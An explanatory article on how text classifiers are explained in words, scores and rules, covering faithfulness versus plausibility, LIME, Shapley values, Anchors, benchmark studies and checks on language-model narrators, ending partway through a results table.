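# Natural-language explanations for text classifiers: how they work, what surveys report about their use, and how their faithfulness is tested

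## What a text classifier does and what it means to explain its decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one or more labels from a fixed list. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, social networks use them to find posts that break their rules, and companies use them to sort customer reviews. A natural-language explanation gives the reason for a label in one or more ordinary sentences, such as "the post breaks the rules because it compares a group of people to animals". Language models have made such explanations easy to produce, but it is much harder to find out whether an explanation accurately describes how the classifier reached its decision.

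### From text to label

*From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for text classification, defines the task as assigning a sequence of words x = [x₁, x₂, …, xₗ] to one or more of c classes. Most modern systems work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a rare word like "unwatchable" may become two or three tokens.

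The labels depend on the task. In sentiment analysis they are usually "positive" and "negative". Content moderation has one label for acceptable posts and several for kinds of violation, such as threats or graphic images. In fact-checking, the input is a claim and some evidence, and the label records whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses a claim that places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the USA. The evidence mentions Los Angeles County, and the classifier has to connect the two phrases.

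Before it outputs a label, a classifier typically computes a score s for each one. The usual way to turn the scores into probabilities is the softmax function, which gives label k the probability

p(k) = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_c)).

An invented sentiment classifier has two labels, "negative" and "positive". Its score for "negative" is always 0, and its score for "positive" is the sum of a weight for each word in the review. The weights are 0.2 for "superb", 1.8 for "grandmother" and 0 for everything else. A weight like the one on "grandmother" can arise if the favourable reviews in the training data happened to mention grandmothers more often. The review "Superb acting. I saw it with my grandmother" has a positive score of 2.0, and the classifier gives it a probability of about 0.88 of being positive. That probability measures how strongly the classifier favours the label, and it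 need not match how often the label is right.

### Word counts, fine-tuned models and prompted models

The invented classifier is a word-count model, the simplest kind. These models ignore word order, and a person can see how they work by reading their weights, as long as there are only a few.

Fine-tuned language models take context into account. The best known is BERT, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. A developer adds a layer that outputs one score per label, then continues the training on thousands of labelled examples. The resulting classifier is more accurate but much harder to interpret, because its roughly one hundred million internal numbers do not correspond one-to-one with words. The network also never receives the rules behind the labels. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of a moderation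 model with downloadable weights, notes that conventional moderation classifiers have to infer the policy from what the flagged examples have in common.

With a large language model, the operator can skip the labelled examples. The prompt contains a list of labels or a full written policy, followed by the text to classify, and the model outputs a label. The operator can change the policy by editing the prompt.

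Fine-tuned models still outperform prompted ones on some tasks and can cost far less to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the two using the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On film reviews, the best prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 96.48, and the best fine-tuned one, a relative of BERT called RoBERTa, scored 94.84. On sorting news stories by topic, RoBERTa led with 94.63 to Claude's 91.35. Classifying a million film reviews cost about $33 with RoBERTa and $2,120 with the best-scoring Claude set-up. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports a similar split, in which prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, while fine-tuned models beat most of them on topic and genre. Newer language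 models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the accuracy figures are probably more out of date than the argument about cost. OpenAI runs small trained classifiers first to select content for slower, more expensive analysis.

Content moderation, though, is moving towards prompting. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues gave several models the written policy of the social network Bluesky, which is about 3,000 words long. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.60 (on a scale from 0 to 1), against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Human annotators judged only 27 of those posts harmful, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. Perspective API, a widely used service that scores comments, will close on December 31, 2026. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the closure as part of a broader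 shift to language-model moderation, but the notice from its developer, Jigsaw (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*), mentions only that AI has evolved and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

### Asking a classifier for its reasons

This shift matters for explanation because, of these classifiers, only a prompted language model can generate an answer to a question about its decision. A word-count model or a fine-tuned BERT outputs numbers, so a person or a second program has to write any explanation in words.

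OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that an operator can ask for either a bare 0 or 1, or a fuller record with the number of the broken rule and a short reason. The guide's sample record gives this reason: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing." An explanation written by the same model that chose the label is a self-explanation. The model also produces a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, so an operator may have two accounts of the same decision.

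Prompted models make it harder to check an explanation by watching how a label's probability changes. Fine-tuned models expose a probability for every label, whereas, as Valdes Gonzalez notes, commercial language-model services typically return only the label or a measure that users cannot compare across providers. OpenAI's sample record has a "confidence" entry with the value "high", but that is also text the model wrote, not a probability.

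Majumdar and colleagues gave models 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled and asked each model for a short justification of its label and the policy passages that supported it. The policy contains 177 rules, and one model, Gemma 4, never cited half of them. Gemma 4 and a second model, Qwen 3.5, cited much the same rules when they chose the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82 between their citation counts), but the correlation fell to 0.58 when they chose different labels. This links the cited rules to the labels but doesn't show that the rules produced them, since a model that chose a label first and then looked for a rule to fit it would leave the same pattern.

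### What "rationale" means

OpenAI's sample record stores its sentence in a field named "rationale", a word that researchers use in different senses. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, use it for short phrases copied from the input, so a paper on "rationales" may contain no written explanations. Sun describes natural-language explanations as "free-text rationales". Mendez Guzman and colleagues cover both senses, calling words taken from the input "extractive" rationales and free sentences "abstractive" rationales, and they describe rationales in general as natural-language explanations.

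In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) prefer the term "highlight" for a selection of words from the input. They also cite an objection that the alternative term "rationale" suggests humanlike intent. They call freely written sentences "free-text explanations", for which "natural-language explanations" is a common synonym.

One of their examples shows how much highlights and free-text explanations differ. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. The first describes a white race dog running on a track, the second describes a white race dog running around his yard, and the correct label is "contradiction". A highlight could mark "track" and "yard" and leave the reader to work out the connection. The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", a fact that appears nowhere in the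 input. Because free text can add information from outside the input, it can explain more than highlights, but it can also include considerations that played no part in the decision.

### One decision or the whole model, afterwards or built in

An explanation can cover a single decision or the whole classifier. Luo and colleagues call these local and global explanations. Their standard example of a globally understandable model is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that a reader can follow to every possible outcome. For the invented sentiment classifier, the two weights are a complete global explanation. A local explanation of its decision on the review above would list contributions of 1.8 points from "grandmother" and 0.2 from "superb". Natural-language explanations are nearly always local, and a true explanation of one decision may not apply to the next.

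Explanations can also be built-in, meaning the classifier itself produces them, or post-hoc, meaning a separate method produces them for an existing classifier. Luo and colleagues' typical example of a post-hoc method is LIME, which repeatedly alters the input and measures how the output changes. Post-hoc methods generally don't affect the classifier's performance, and some need no access to its internals.

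The term "built-in" covers very different cases. In a decision tree, the path through the questions is both the explanation and the computation. Luo and colleagues also apply the term to a neural network that writes an explanatory sentence while making its prediction, even though the process that produces the sentence is as opaque as the one that produces the label. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention weights, numbers inside many language models that govern how much each token draws on the others. Researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until several studies cast doubt on that view.

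### Faithfulness and plausibility

In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

The invented classifier shows that an explanation can seem plausible without identifying what drove the decision, and vice versa. Suppose someone explains its verdict with the sentence "The review is positive because it calls the acting superb." Most readers would accept this, but "superb" supplied only a tenth of the score, and without it the probability of "positive" would still be about 0.86. Readers would find "The review is positive because it contains the word 'grandmother'" absurd, yet this explanation is almost complete, since removing "grandmother" lowers the probability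 to 0.55.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common way of producing plausible explanations, in which a developer trains a separate text generator on explanations written by people and uses it to explain the classifier's decisions. The generator learns to imitate human explanations, but nothing in its training guarantees that its output has any connection to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this dangerous where decisions have legal consequences. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may be in a worse position than one who sees no explanation.

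They therefore argue that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The argument clearly fails for models as small as the invented one, where anyone can compare the explanation with the weights, but it seems hard to dispute for a large neural network. They also rule out scoring explanations against the correct labels, because a faithful method must explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

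They also reject the test of whether people make better decisions with the explanation. If a system highlighted random meaningful words whenever the classifier was right and random punctuation marks whenever it was wrong, users would soon learn to distrust labels that came with highlighted punctuation. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier chose its label. These explanations would be useful but not faithful, so Sun treats utility as a separate quality.

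Jacovi and Goldberg's other main proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model itself leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which the two disagree. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and think it is better to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. On this view, the "superb" sentence is a poor explanation but not a wholly false one. They don't specify how much faithfulness is enough. That presumably depends on the use, since a developer hunting for errors can tolerate a rougher account than a court can.

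The definition relies on the phrase "reasoning process" without specifying what that means for a neural network. Later the same year, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and redefined it in terms of cause, so that a faithful explanation attributes the decision to what caused it in the model. This definition is easier to work with because an experimenter can change a suspected cause and see whether the label changes. Researchers still have not agreed on a single measure. Sun notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, such as how well an observer can predict the model's outputs from the explanation, and each proxy depends on its own assumptions.

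## What word scores, rules and sentences each say about the same decision

The invented classifier with a weight on "grandmother" only adds up the weights of the words, so its list of weights is a complete explanation. Most classifiers also respond to combinations of words. For these, a score for each word, an if-then rule and a sentence can explain the same decision quite differently, as a slightly more complicated invented classifier shows.

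The classifier's input is the review "The plot is thin but the acting is not bad". The score starts at 0.5. The word "thin" subtracts 1, "bad" subtracts 2, and having both "not" and "bad" anywhere in the review adds 3. No other word affects the score. The classifier labels a review "positive" if its total is above zero, so this review, which scores 0.5 − 1 − 2 + 3 = 0.5, is labeled "positive".

Since only three words matter, keeping or deleting each of them gives eight versions of the review:

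| Scoring words kept | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | positive |
| thin | −0.5 | negative |
| not | 0.5 | positive |
| bad | −1.5 | negative |
| thin, not | −0.5 | negative |
| thin, bad | −2.5 | negative |
| not, bad | 1.5 | positive |
| thin, not, bad | 0.5 | positive |

LIME, Shapley values and Anchors are three common methods for explaining a classifier's decision, and they need only the classifier's outputs on altered inputs. LIME and Shapley values produce feature attributions, which give every word a number, while Anchors produces rules.

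### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It builds a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the classifier. A global surrogate imitates the classifier on all inputs, whereas LIME's only has to be right in the neighbourhood of one input x. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

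L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the classifier, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complicated models. For text, g is a weighted sum with one on-off variable per word:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d.

Here zⱼ is 1 if word j remains in the altered text and 0 if it was removed. The loss L is the sum of πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all the altered texts.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard code does:

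1. It makes 5,000 altered copies of the text. For each copy it picks at random how many distinct words to delete, then which ones.
2. It records the classifier's output on every copy, normally the probability of one label.
3. It gives each copy a weight π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), where s of the d distinct words are gone and ν is a setting called the bandwidth, 0.25 by default.
4. It fits the weights w by linear regression and shows the user the largest ones.

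The example review has eight distinct words. A copy that lacks one of them gets a weight of 0.97, and a copy that lacks six gets 0.14, so the copies closest to the original have the most influence on the fit.

For simplicity, suppose LIME fits the raw score and weights the eight versions in the table equally. The best fit is −1 for "thin", −0.5 for "bad" and +1.5 for "not", with a starting value of −0.25. These add up to −0.25, so the surrogate classifies the review as negative. It misses the true score by 0.75 on all eight versions. No weighted sum can do better, because the effect of "not" depends on whether "bad" is present.

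Now suppose that the surrogate is fitted only to the original review and the three versions with one word missing. It matches all four scores exactly, with −1 for "thin", +3 for "not" and +1 for "bad". The weight of "bad" changes from negative to positive because, although the word lowers the score on its own, deleting it from this review also removes the +3 for "not" and "bad" together. The score then falls to −0.5 and the label becomes negative. With LIME's own sampling and default bandwidth, the weight of "bad" is about −0.03, so the word would seem hardly to matter.

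Mardaoui and Garreau observed the same kind of reversal on a real review, where the word "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, but they proved that LIME gives large weights to the right words for simple decision trees and for linear models. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest showing users how well the surrogate fits.

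Word scores can still expose serious faults, even without exact weights. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

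### Shapley values: sharing out the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to explanation methods under the name SHAP. The value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where M is the number of words, v(S) is the classifier's output when it has only the words in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i. In other words, add the words one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output changes when word i arrives, and take the average.

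The three scoring words can be added in six orders. "Thin" changes the score by −1 in all of them. "Bad" changes it by −2 in the three orders where it comes before "not" and by −2 + 3 = +1 in the three where it comes after, an average of −0.5. "Not" changes it by 0 when it comes before "bad" and by +3 when it comes after, an average of +1.5. The calculation therefore splits the +3 for the pair equally between the two words.

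Adding these values to the starting score gives 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 0.5, which is the classifier's total. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and combine it with two others. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a value of zero. Consistency means that a word's value does not fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. They prove that among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties.

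LIME's equal-weight fit gave the same scores for the three words as the Shapley method, but the wrong total. Lundberg and Lee prove that different weights for the altered copies make LIME's regression return Shapley values. For three words, these weights force the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on the full review and on the version with no scoring words, and count the other six versions equally.

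The values are unique but easy to misread. Deleting "bad" would lower the score by 1, although a reader could take its value of −0.5 to mean that the score would rise by 0.5. The values also depend on which output is explained. If v is the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) instead of the score, the values become −0.5 for "thin", +0.5 for "not" and 0 for "bad", even though deleting "bad" changes the label.

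Calculating Shapley values exactly also requires the output for every combination of words, of which there are eight for three words and more than a billion for thirty. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes approximations, such as sampling combinations, and shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Most classifiers also cannot accept an input with a word missing, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over possible values of the absent features. The example avoids this problem because an absent word adds nothing to its score.

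### Anchors: searching for a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the weighted sum with a rule. For text, an anchor is a set of words A from the input that is nearly enough to guarantee the label, whatever happens to the other words. The method scores a rule on two quantities:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z contains every word in A )

cov(A) = P( z contains every word in A )

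Here z is a randomly altered copy of the input x. Precision is the share of rule-matching copies that keep the original label, and coverage is the share of all copies that match the rule. Anchors searches for the rule A with the highest coverage among those that satisfy P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. The condition includes the outer probability because the program can only estimate precision from samples.

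The search starts from an empty rule, "always positive", which matches everything. If each scoring word outside the rule is kept half the time, this rule has a precision of 0.5 on the example. Adding "thin" gives a precision of 0.25, adding "bad" gives 0.5, and adding "not" gives 0.75. "If not, then positive" is therefore the best one-word rule, but its precision is below 0.95, so the search adds a second word. "Not" and "thin" together have a precision of 0.5. "If not and bad, then positive" has a precision of 1, so the search can stop. Its coverage is 0.25, because both words remain in a quarter of the copies.

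With a real classifier, the program must estimate these precisions from samples. It draws more samples for the rules that are hardest to tell apart, until it can identify the best ones with confidence. It keeps the ten best candidates at each length, so that a poor first word doesn't restrict the rest of the search.

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) uses "coverage" in a second sense, to mean the share of documents in a collection that contain the rule's words. In its example, a restaurant review is classified as positive because it contains "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". This rule has a precision of 0.97 and applies to 12% of the reviews. The paper also found that the default code looks for the shortest rule instead of computing coverage, since shorter rules tend to apply more widely.

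A precision guarantee of 0.95 applies only to altered copies of one text. Take the review "The acting is bad", which the example classifier scores at −1.5. If Anchors only deletes words, no copy will contain "not", so "if bad, then negative" has a precision of 1. The rule is wrong about "The plot is thin but the acting is not bad". Ribeiro and colleagues consider conflicting anchors unlikely, partly because of the precision guarantee. That reasoning seems too optimistic when the copies differ systematically from the texts people write. Their paper describes replacing words with similar ones, which gives more natural copies, but Lopardo and colleagues report that the released code by default substitutes a meaningless token with probability 1/2.

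Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, found that Anchors can drop a word from its rule when the review repeats that word more often. They used a classifier that returns "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", the rule included "very", but with a fifth "very" in the review, it did not. Anchors deletes each copy of a word independently, so the chance that at least one "very" survives is 1 − 1/2⁴ ≈ 0.94 with four copies and 1 − 1/2⁵ ≈ 0.97 with five. Only with five copies does the rule meet the 0.95 threshold without including "very". LIME avoids this problem because it deletes all copies of a word together.

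### Two sentences about the same review

Another explanation of the decision is the sentence "'not bad' outweighs 'thin'". It names all three words that affect the score, puts them on the correct sides and treats "not bad" as a unit. It is true in the sense that the classifier rates a review with all three words as positive. But "outweighs" is slightly too strong, because "not" and "bad" together contribute −2 + 3 = +1, which exactly cancels the −1 for "thin". The total is positive only because the starting score is 0.5.

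"The reviewer praises the acting" reads more naturally and is probably what most people would say about the review. But "acting" has no weight in this classifier, and changing it to "catering" leaves the score at 0.5. The sentence is partly right if "praises" is taken as a paraphrase of "not bad", which does count. Its faithfulness therefore depends on how a reader interprets it, a problem that does not arise with a list of numbers or a rule.

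### What each form can express

Word scores and rules represent combinations such as negation differently. Word scores have to divide the effect of "not bad" between two words, and the +1.5 for "not" could mislead someone who applies it elsewhere. In "The plot is thin and not good", "not" adds nothing and the score is −0.5. A rule can include the combination directly, but it leaves out opposing evidence. For example, "if not and bad, then positive" doesn't show that "thin" counts against the review.

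A rule can also omit other sufficient reasons for the same label. Lopardo and Garreau tested a classifier that returns "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, LIME gave weight to all three, while Anchors returned only "good", since that was the shortest sufficient rule. A sentence could state that the review met both conditions and that either was sufficient.

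Absent words are harder to account for with word scores and rules. "The acting is bad" is classified as negative partly because "not" is missing, since adding it would raise the score from −1.5 to 1.5. LIME and Anchors alter only the words in the text, and the missingness property sets an absent word's Shapley value to zero. Lopardo and colleagues note one proposal to extend Anchors to absent words. A sentence can mention the absent word directly, as in "negative because 'bad' appears without 'not'".

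Sentences can also include background knowledge, as in the earlier example of the race track and the yard. This is an advantage if the classifier uses such knowledge. A large language model may detect sarcasm or take into account that reviewers often forgive a thin plot, and scores for individual words cannot express either. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues noted in the LIME paper that if an image model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of important patches can explain why. The example classifier has no background knowledge about films, so any that appeared in its explanation would be invented.

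The forms also differ in how specific they are. A rule gives a definite prediction for every text that contains its words and none for other texts. Word scores give exact quantities but no boundary, so a reader has to guess how different another review can be before the scores stop applying. The word "outweighs" in the sentence explanation gives neither a quantity nor a boundary, though a more careful writer could supply both in a longer sentence.

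Reading the scores takes some technical knowledge, since the reader has to know the starting value and the units, and then add the scores up. Rules are easier. In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some machine-learning training to predict a model's outputs, and to answer "I don't know" when unsure. On data about people's incomes, students who had seen one rule were right in every prediction they made, compared with 68.3% for those who had seen one LIME explanation. They also took 13 seconds per prediction instead of 28.5. But they made predictions in only 43.1% of cases, compared with 89.2%. On data about rearrests, accuracy after one explanation was about 98% with either method. None of the tasks was text classification. Sentences are the easiest to read, since the reader only has to know the language, which is partly why an unfaithful one can go unnoticed.

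A program can test word scores by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how the output changes, and it can test a rule by generating texts that match it and counting how many get the predicted label. To test a sentence such as "'not bad' outweighs 'thin'", a person or a language model must first decide which words it refers to and what should happen if they change. Narrated explanations, which put existing scores or rules into words, are easier to check because they can be compared with the original numbers.

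### A benchmark with no place for sentences

In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) evaluated word scores and rules together. They reviewed 29 explanation methods and sorted them by output into "features" and "rules", with no category for sentences. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* sorts explanations into numeric, rule-based, visual, textual and mixed. Of these, only the textual category has no group of methods that work on any model. Cesarini and colleagues may have left out sentences partly because they tested only methods that work on any model.

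They used 50,000 film reviews from the website IMDB, half positive and half negative, and trained three classifiers on 80% of them. The best was a support vector classifier, a model that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. Its accuracy was 0.863, and they used it for the rest of the benchmark. They varied the number of words available as features from 10 to 10,000. Afterwards they showed people four kinds of explanation:

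| Explanation | Form | Applies to | Benchmark result at 10,000 word features | Mean satisfaction (1 to 5) | People who trusted it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression surrogate | word weights | all reviews | fidelity 0.99 | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree surrogate | rules | all reviews | fidelity 0.76 | 2.96 | 9 |
| LIME | word scores | one review | faithfulness correlation 0.92 | 2.55 | 2 |
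| Anchors | rule | reviews that match the rule | coverage 0.07 | 2.62 | 1 |

Fidelity is the share of reviews on which a surrogate and the classifier choose the same label. Cesarini and colleagues conclude that explanations based on features have higher fidelity than those based on rules, but their design favoured that result. Their support vector classifier had a linear kernel, so its score was a weighted sum of word features. The logistic regression surrogate also uses a weighted sum, so it could copy the classifier almost perfectly, while the decision tree surrogate had to approximate that sum with 20 rules. A classifier that relied heavily on combinations of words might have narrowed the gap or reversed it.

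The benchmark may not have tested negation. Cesarini and colleagues removed stop words (very common words such as "the") and cite the Natural Language Toolkit for this step. The toolkit's standard English list includes "not". If they used that list, the classifier would have received the example review as "plot thin acting bad".

Their results for Anchors support the doubt about its precision guarantee. On a sample of 50 reviews, the rules contained 1.4 words on average, each matched about 7% of reviews, and their average correctness was 0.65. This is presumably the share of matching reviews that got the label the rule predicts, since rules that match so few reviews could not be correct on 65% of all reviews. If so, rules selected for a precision of about 0.95 on altered copies of one review were right only about two-thirds of the time on other reviews.

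Most of these measures cannot be compared across output types. Fidelity can, as long as the explanation predicts labels by itself, as both surrogates do. LIME's 0.92 is a correlation between the summed scores of a set of words and the change in the classifier's output when the program alters those words. It is not on the same scale as the decision tree's 0.76 or Anchors' 0.65, although Cesarini and colleagues report both LIME's and Anchors' figures as "completeness". Coverage exists only for rules, and even there the tree's 0.48 describes its rules over the whole dataset, whereas Anchors' 0.07 is an average for single rules. Simplicity is also measured differently, by number, length and overlap for rules and by how evenly the weight is spread for word scores.

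Running time and stability can be measured for every form of explanation. Stability is whether a second run gives the same explanation, so measuring it for sentences requires deciding whether two differently worded sentences count as the same.

Another approach converts one form into the other. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) turns an anchor into feature scores with the formula Cᵢ = 1 − nᵢ/n, where n is the number of samples in the dataset and nᵢ is the number that satisfy the rule's condition on feature i. Applied to words, this would give "bad" a higher score than "not" if fewer reviews contained "bad", regardless of how either word affected the classifier's output. The conversion allows rules to be compared with word scores, but it measures how restrictive each condition is rather than how much the word contributed.

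Cesarini and colleagues recruited 42 people online for the user study. Each participant classified eight reviews as positive or negative, four with an explanation and four without, and the researchers timed each answer. Rules reduced response times more clearly than word scores did, and the researchers judged Anchors the most useful of the four methods. Participants also rated the explanations and chose the one they trusted most, with 39 valid answers to that last question.

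Anchors was the most useful explanation by response time, but only one participant trusted it most. Twenty-seven most trusted the logistic regression weights, which describe the classifier as a whole rather than its decision on a particular review. Some of those who preferred the decision tree said that its words were "really related to the movie" or that it "sounds like a review", which are judgements of plausibility. Participants classified the reviews themselves rather than predicting what the classifier would do, so their answers are not evidence of whether any of the four explanations was faithful.

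## How explanatory sentences are produced

To produce explanations as sentences rather than weights or rules, a developer can use a program to put existing scores into words, train a generator on human-written explanations, or ask a large language model to give reasons for its own label. These methods connect the explanation to the classifier differently, so they can fail in different ways.

### Narrating scores and rules

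The simplest way to produce a narrated explanation is to fill in a template, a fixed text with gaps. A template for word scores could be "The classifier chose [label]. The word that counted most for this label was [word], and the word that counted most against it was [word]." For the "not bad" review, the Shapley values were +1.5 for "not", −0.5 for "bad" and −1 for "thin", so the program would fill the gaps with "positive", "not" and "thin".

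Cambria, Malandri and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on XAI and natural language explanations*, compare template-based generation to a mail merge. Most of the systems they found that produce natural-language explanations used simple methods of this kind. Templates are effective and easy to control, but their fixed wording can sound unnatural. The alternative they describe is end-to-end generation, in which a system learns its wording from a large collection of data that people have matched with text.

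A template can also answer only the questions its developer foresaw. Cambria and colleagues imagine a conversation with a system that sorts job adverts. The user asks why it chose "Data engineer", and the system points to the words "Data" and "Architect". A template could produce that answer from word scores. The user then asks why the word "senior" made no difference. A data scientist would be given a statistic about the word's frequency in the training data, while the system's developer would be told that "senior" is on the list of words the program discards. Neither fact is in the word scores, so a narrator would need access to the training data and the code. Cambria and colleagues knew of no system that could handle the whole conversation.

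A language model can make the narration more fluent. EvalxNLP, a toolkit for comparing feature attributions on text classifiers, sends the attribution scores to a language model (Llama 3.3 by default) and displays its summary alongside a heatmap of the words. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the toolkit on the review "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", which a fine-tuned classifier got wrong. They ask the language model only to restate the scores, not to explain why the classifier chose its label, because it might invent a reason.

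That restriction is only part of the request, so it can't guarantee that the output follows it. Dhaini and colleagues don't describe any step that checks the finished summary against the scores. Their 20 test users rated the toolkit favourably, but this was before the language model was added, so the ratings aren't evidence about the sentences it writes.

The summary also depends on which scores the language model receives. EvalxNLP offers eight attribution methods. In a trial on film reviews, DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness, while SHAP agreed most closely with the words that people had highlighted. If a developer chose SHAP for that reason and then had a language model describe its scores fluently, both steps would make the explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

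### Errors in the scores and errors in the telling

A narrated explanation can be wrong because the scores are misleading or because the sentences misreport them. The template's output for the "not bad" review reports the Shapley values correctly, but those values divide the combined effect of "not" and "bad" between the two words, and rewording the output cannot recover it.

A language model given the same table might write, "The word 'bad' counts in the review's favour because 'not' negates it." This is a sensible reading of the review, but it contradicts the table, where "bad" has a value of −0.5. If the scores had come from the surrogate that matched only the closest copies of the review, "bad" would have had a weight of +1 and the same sentence would have been accurate. A checker therefore needs the exact scores that the language model received to find errors in its explanation.

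Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured the two kinds of error separately. The model uses six kinds of data to estimate the probability that someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. It classifies patients rather than texts, but the narration works the same way. For 307 patients with complete records, Kamalov hid every combination of the four costly kinds of data: MRI scans, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype.

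When a test is missing, the system has to put something in its place, such as the average result, and that substitute can receive a Shapley value like any other input. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and measures it as a share of the total:

phantom share = Σ |φₖ| over the missing kinds of data / Σ |φₖ| over all kinds of data.

Across five ways of handling missing data, the average share of credit was between 12% and 23%. When all four tests were missing, it was between 28% and 45%. The table already contains all of this credit before the narrator starts writing.

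Whether this is an error depends on what the scores are meant to describe. The model did use the substituted value, so a score for that value may be faithful to the model, but a sentence that presents the score as evidence about the patient is misleading. Some of the five methods also let the model detect that a test is missing, which can be informative in itself, and Kamalov acknowledges that the measure can't separate this effect from credit for substituted values. The phantom share also depends on the Shapley baseline. When gaps were filled with averages, the share was zero if the baseline consisted of the same averages and about 18% with a different baseline.

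Four language models then turned the scores into 51,200 short reports for doctors. Three were open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5. Another language model split each report into individual claims, and a program checked them by type:

- It compared a claim about direction, such as "the memory tests raise the risk", with the sign of the score.
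- It compared a claim about which factor mattered more with the order of the scores.
- It marked any claim that used a missing test as evidence as wrong.
- For a claim about whether a missing test would change the prediction, it used the model's output with the real result restored. A change of at least 0.10 in the probability counted as a real one.

The checker turned out to miss most claims about direction, so Kamalov had language-model judges measure those on a sample of reports. In each cell below, the first figure is for the three Qwen models together and the second is for Claude:

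| Instructions to the narrator | Missing tests acknowledged | Direction claims that match the scores | Correct claims about what a missing test would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report | 48% / 90% | 87% / 99.9% | 39% / 17% |
| Write a report and name the listed missing tests | 88% / 88% | 88% / 99.9% | 27% / 6% |
| Fill in a fixed template | 85% / 95% | 86% / 100% | 41% / 82% |
| Fill in the template, then revise claims that fail the check | 84% / 95% | 88% / 100% | 69% / 99.9% |

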